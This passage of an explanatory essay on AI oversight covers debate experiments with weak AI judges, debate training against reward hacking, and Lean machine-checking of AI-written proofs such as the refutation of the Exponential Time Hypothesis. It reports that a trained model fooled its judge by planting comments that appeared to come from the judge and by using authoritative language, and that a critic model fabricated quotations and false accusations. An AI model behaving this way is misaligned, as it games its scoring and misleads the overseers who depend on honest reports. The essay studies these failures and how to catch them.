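| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

In the first three pairings, the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before, so it became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising right and wrong answers, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement without checking it.

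A judge's ability to solve the problems did not predict whether debate would help. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles, but it could check a specific objection, such as a square that didn't fit the pattern. This explanation rests on only five pairings and could easily be wrong. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and instead describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

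Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first objection, and further rounds made no measurable difference. A developer could therefore save money by asking for a single critique. But the complexity result depends on many rounds that gradually narrow the dispute. These judges could already see the whole problem and answer, so their success shows that criticism helps a capable checker, but not that debate lets judges assess problems as far beyond their own ability as the complexity result suggests.

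### Training against a judge that models can fool

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate for its original purpose, training models. They wanted to know whether a critic would prevent reward hacking, which is when a model learns to exploit errors in how its work is scored. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the official answers and did not change during training.

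Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It declared problems flawed, used authoritative language, and inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

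With a critic, the model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the official answers. Debate therefore closed 45 per cent of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

The gain of two percentage points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That stability matters more in practice, because a developer without the official answers would not know when to stop training.

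Kenton and colleagues also had to restrain the critic. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer text. They solved this by penalising critiques over a set limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They believe that debate training will teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way. The drawback of a word limit is that some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

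Even with a limit, the critic did not become honest. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious objections, but it earned rewards only when the judge ruled against the solution. Late in training, it rarely conceded and often quibbled over the problem's wording. When the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question. The weakened judge often believed it. Letting the proposer reply to the critique made the judge more reliable.

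The proposer can improve even when the critic raises spurious objections, since a correct solution may still be its best chance of winning. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment in which accuracy rose although the critic had learned to win with such objections. A developer who only wants a better problem-solver may be able to tolerate this, but someone reading a debate to decide whether a particular answer is right cannot, because they rely on the critic's objections as evidence.

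In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critic could learn to recognise correct solutions, but it learned to persuade the judge only slowly. This casts some doubt on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a critic can know the truth and still fail to convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

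Kenton and colleagues could see all of this only because mathematics problems have known answers. In a field without known answers, the rising rewards of the model trained without a critic would have looked like steady progress.

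## Machine-checked proofs of results that few people understand

The AI judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment gave high marks to wrong solutions that used authoritative language. The verifiers in the prover-verifier games had learned from examples what to accept. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a strict formal language, instead applies the same fixed rules to every step, so persuasive wording doesn't affect the result. Someone who relies on it doesn't have to follow the argument.

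In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems with proofs that almost nobody could follow at first. Many of these proofs came with a version for the proof assistant Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains formal statements and their proofs. This is a complete example:

```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the statement that for any two propositions p and q, if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. The letter h stands for a proof of "p and q", which Lean stores as a pair: a proof of p followed by a proof of q. The second line is the proof, which pairs the two parts of h in the opposite order.

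In Lean, every proof is a data object like this pair, and every statement specifies what kind of object would prove it. A small program called the kernel checks that the object is of the right kind. Here the statement requires a proof of q followed by a proof of p, which h.2 and h.1 provide. If the second line were ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, the first part would prove p instead of q, and the kernel would reject the pair. The check is the same whatever p and q stand for.

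Lean also includes much larger programs that help people and AI systems construct proofs. Faults in those programs do not matter much, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

Machine checking works even when a proof is too long to read. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The theorem fits on a line or two, but Anthropic's Lean proof of it runs to 13 million lines, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. At 400 lines an hour, reading the proof would take 32,500 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. The blogger instead checked the whole proof on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

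Bainbridge's question about who would notice when an automatic alarm was not working also applies to the kernel. In July 2026, someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of a famous conjecture that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. An outdated version of the main independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's creator recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the developers had a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a newer checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Mathematicians used this checker in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

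### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file. Someone still has to confirm that this statement is the intended one.

In an example from the Xena Project, a programmer writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Nobody could prove it, and the failure would eventually reveal the mistake.

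A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the programmer tries to exclude zero but types a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is less than zero, so the statement covers no cases and is trivially true. The kernel would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might believe the proof established Fermat's Last Theorem.

A mathematician who knows Lean would spot either error at once. Other statements are much harder to read because they depend on long definitions. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. The blogger considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that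 the definitions are right. This is reasonable for accidental errors, because most of them would probably make such a detailed theorem false. The proof is less reassuring if an AI system wrote the definitions and could have chosen ones that made the theorem easier to prove.

Gaps between what a paper claims and what its Lean code proves are common. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. The Xena Project found that for about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. In *The Footprint Moved* (2026), Artificial Wasteland reports a similar problem on its own website. Six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but 13 statements on its pages claimed more than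 the files proved.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether a set of switches can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition involves three switches, for example "A is on, or B is on, or C is off". With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so trying them all for 100 switches could take about 10³⁰ attempts. In August 2026, the fastest known method took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. For 100 switches, that is roughly 420 billion steps.

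The number 1.307ⁿ equals 2^(0.386n). In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Under ETH, researchers could hope to reduce 0.386, but only to some limit above zero. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis, usually to show that some other problem is hard.

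On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written proof that ETH is false. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of the new algorithm as roughly

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The O allows for a constant factor. Apart from that factor, log log n / √log n takes the place of c, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. No fixed c can therefore be a lower limit. The Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time, in which log log n is squared:

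| Number of switches, n | Replacement for c in the paper | Replacement for c in the Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁵⁶ | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 2^(2³²) | 0.0005 | 0.016 |

Both columns fall towards zero, so either running time refutes ETH. But the theorem in OpenAI's paper differs slightly from the one that Lean checked, and a person had to notice that the difference was harmless. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider read the formal statement the day after the announcement and concluded, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound.

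Szeider also calculated that the version of the algorithm with the paper's best running time does better than trying every setting only for inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Nobody could therefore have tested the result by running the algorithm, so the only possible evidence for it was a proof.

Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), at about the same time. The title means that the exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. The paper reports that an internal Claude model found the main algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. The site that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

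Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) criticises how Anthropic reviewed the work. Its headline is only partly fair, because Lean's kernel checked the inferences, and that check works the same whoever wrote the proof. But copies of the models that wrote the Lean proof also reviewed it, and AI models rather than people compared it with the printed paper. Copies of a model may well misread a definition in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that the formal statement matches the paper, which is the one thing the kernel cannot check. Anthropic kept the file containing the formal statement short so that people could check it. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has since read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers.

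Another gap is that both Lean proofs count steps on a simplified theoretical machine, while the papers give running times for something closer to an ordinary computer. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) helps explain why such gaps occur. Some facts about running times are so obvious that authors don't mention them, but proving them in Lean takes a lot of work. On 6 November, Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, reported machine checks that connected the two kinds of machine for both proofs. Some connecting steps are still in ordinary prose, and Toledo notes that whether Lean's definition of ETH matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem".

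### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

OpenAI's announcement of 26 October, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, describes its AI-written manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups to work out what the results meant.

One result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force. Yang and Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954 (4 gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026). Physicists had long relied on the quantum version without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). OpenAI's model proved that it is, and Lean again checked the proof.

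Five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross reviewed the work. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory.

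A much simpler existence claim can go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone wants to prove that there is a prime number above 100, but the formal statement requires only a whole number above 100. A valid proof could then use 102, which would establish nothing about primes. If the proof uses 101 instead, a reviewer can add the missing requirement and confirm that 101 meets it.

The committee did something similar on a far harder problem. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests of their own, and OpenAI's construction passed them. Writing those tests required thoroughly understanding what makes a theory Yang–Mills theory, but not every step in the proof. In an earlier statement, dated 3 November, the committee described the same division of labour, with the experts checking that the definitions matched the standard ones and that the formal version agreed with the informal one.

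They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. Lean can list the axioms and earlier theorems that a proof uses, but it doesn't record where the ideas came from, so a reviewer has to know the literature to judge whether they are properly credited.

The committee had caused controversy by keeping OpenAI's material private during the review. On 25 November it released the rest, marked as unassessed, and called on physicists to decide together how long such reviews should delay publication. Its members still thought a short delay was worthwhile, because readers would then receive a result with an account of what it did and did not establish.

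### Recovering the understanding afterwards

People could check proofs without understanding them long before computers did. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student on a difficult manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he writes, "I had nothing." He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

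People quickly regained this kind of understanding after the refutation of ETH. By 28 October, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, accepting a slower running time to make the argument clearer. Within a month, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, had outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

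The effort can still be considerable. Novaknown reports that OpenAI's first version of the ETH paper was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the hypothesis, so they are unusually well placed to judge whether the formal definition matches what they meant. They are examining the result with Ryan Williams of MIT, but had published no report by 28 November.

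Researchers also need to understand a proof to know what follows from it, because the kernel checks only that the proof is valid. The refutation removes the support for many claims that other problems are hard, but Fortnow points out that those claims may still be true. The algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem that can be translated into 3-SAT. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the translation adds so many switches that the algorithm gives no speedup.

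A readable proof also helps when people can easily check a method's results but not its speed. Suppose an AI system invents a new method for finding minimum spanning trees. Given a set of towns and the cost of each possible cable between them, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects all the towns.

For any particular network, you can easily check that a proposed tree is the cheapest by confirming that each unused cable costs at least as much as every cable on the tree's route between the same two towns. But no number of correct trees would show that the method is always fast, so that claim would need a proof. If someone simplified the proof, other researchers could judge the argument themselves and build on it.

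A readable paper can also differ from the proof that Lean checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and concludes that the two versions do not correspond. If a formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, its Lean proof establishes the theorem whatever the paper contains. But people who study the paper may learn an argument that Lean never checked, much as readers of a chain of thought may learn a justification that the model never used.

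Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can reliably translate every mathematical text into Lean without changing its meaning, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, and it doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking one short statement, which is enough for someone who only needs the theorem.

### Claims that have no precise statement

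Mathematicians could check these results without following the proofs because they already had precise definitions or could write them. Most decisions that people might hand to an AI system lack comparably precise definitions.

A doctor considering an AI system's treatment plan wants to know whether the patient will do better with it than with the alternatives. To turn this into a theorem, somebody would have to write equations for how the patient's body responds to each drug and how the disease develops, and decide how many extra months of life would justify a given side effect. The kernel could then confirm that the plan is the best one according to those equations. If the equations were wrong about the patient, the plan could do harm even though the proof was valid.

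Policies have the same problem, and people also disagree about what a policy should achieve. An AI system might prove that a pension fund will stay solvent if wages grow by 2 per cent a year. The proof would be useful, but it would not show whether wages will grow that fast or whether the pensions are fair.

Nobody has defined "trying to deceive" in terms of the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers could try to prove that a deception probe's score always stays below its threshold, but this wouldn't prove that the model never tries to deceive, because the probe is based on a fallible guess about what deception looks like.

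However, overseers can often specify part of what they want. For medical software, they could require that no treatment plan exceed a maximum dose or combine two drugs from a list of dangerous pairs. A proof that the software meets these requirements covers every plan it could produce, whereas tests cover only the cases somebody tried. But a plan that gives a seriously ill patient no treatment would meet both requirements.

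Partial specifications are most useful for ruling out particular harms, because they apply whatever the machine's motives are. A company could prove that the software confining an agent never lets it change the files that test its work. A cleverer agent could not get around this by argument. But the proof covers only the routes the specification describes, so an agent that can send email might still persuade an employee to change the files.

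The encryption software that resets its message counter is another good candidate. Its owner could require a proof that the program never uses the same key and counter for two messages. An attempt to prove this would fail for the faulty program, and nobody would have to work out whether the agent that wrote it was careless or malicious. Someone would first have to know that repeating a counter is dangerous, and to include restarts in the formal description of the computer, because the program resets its counter only when it restarts. If the description left restarts out, the kernel would accept a valid proof that the faulty program is safe.
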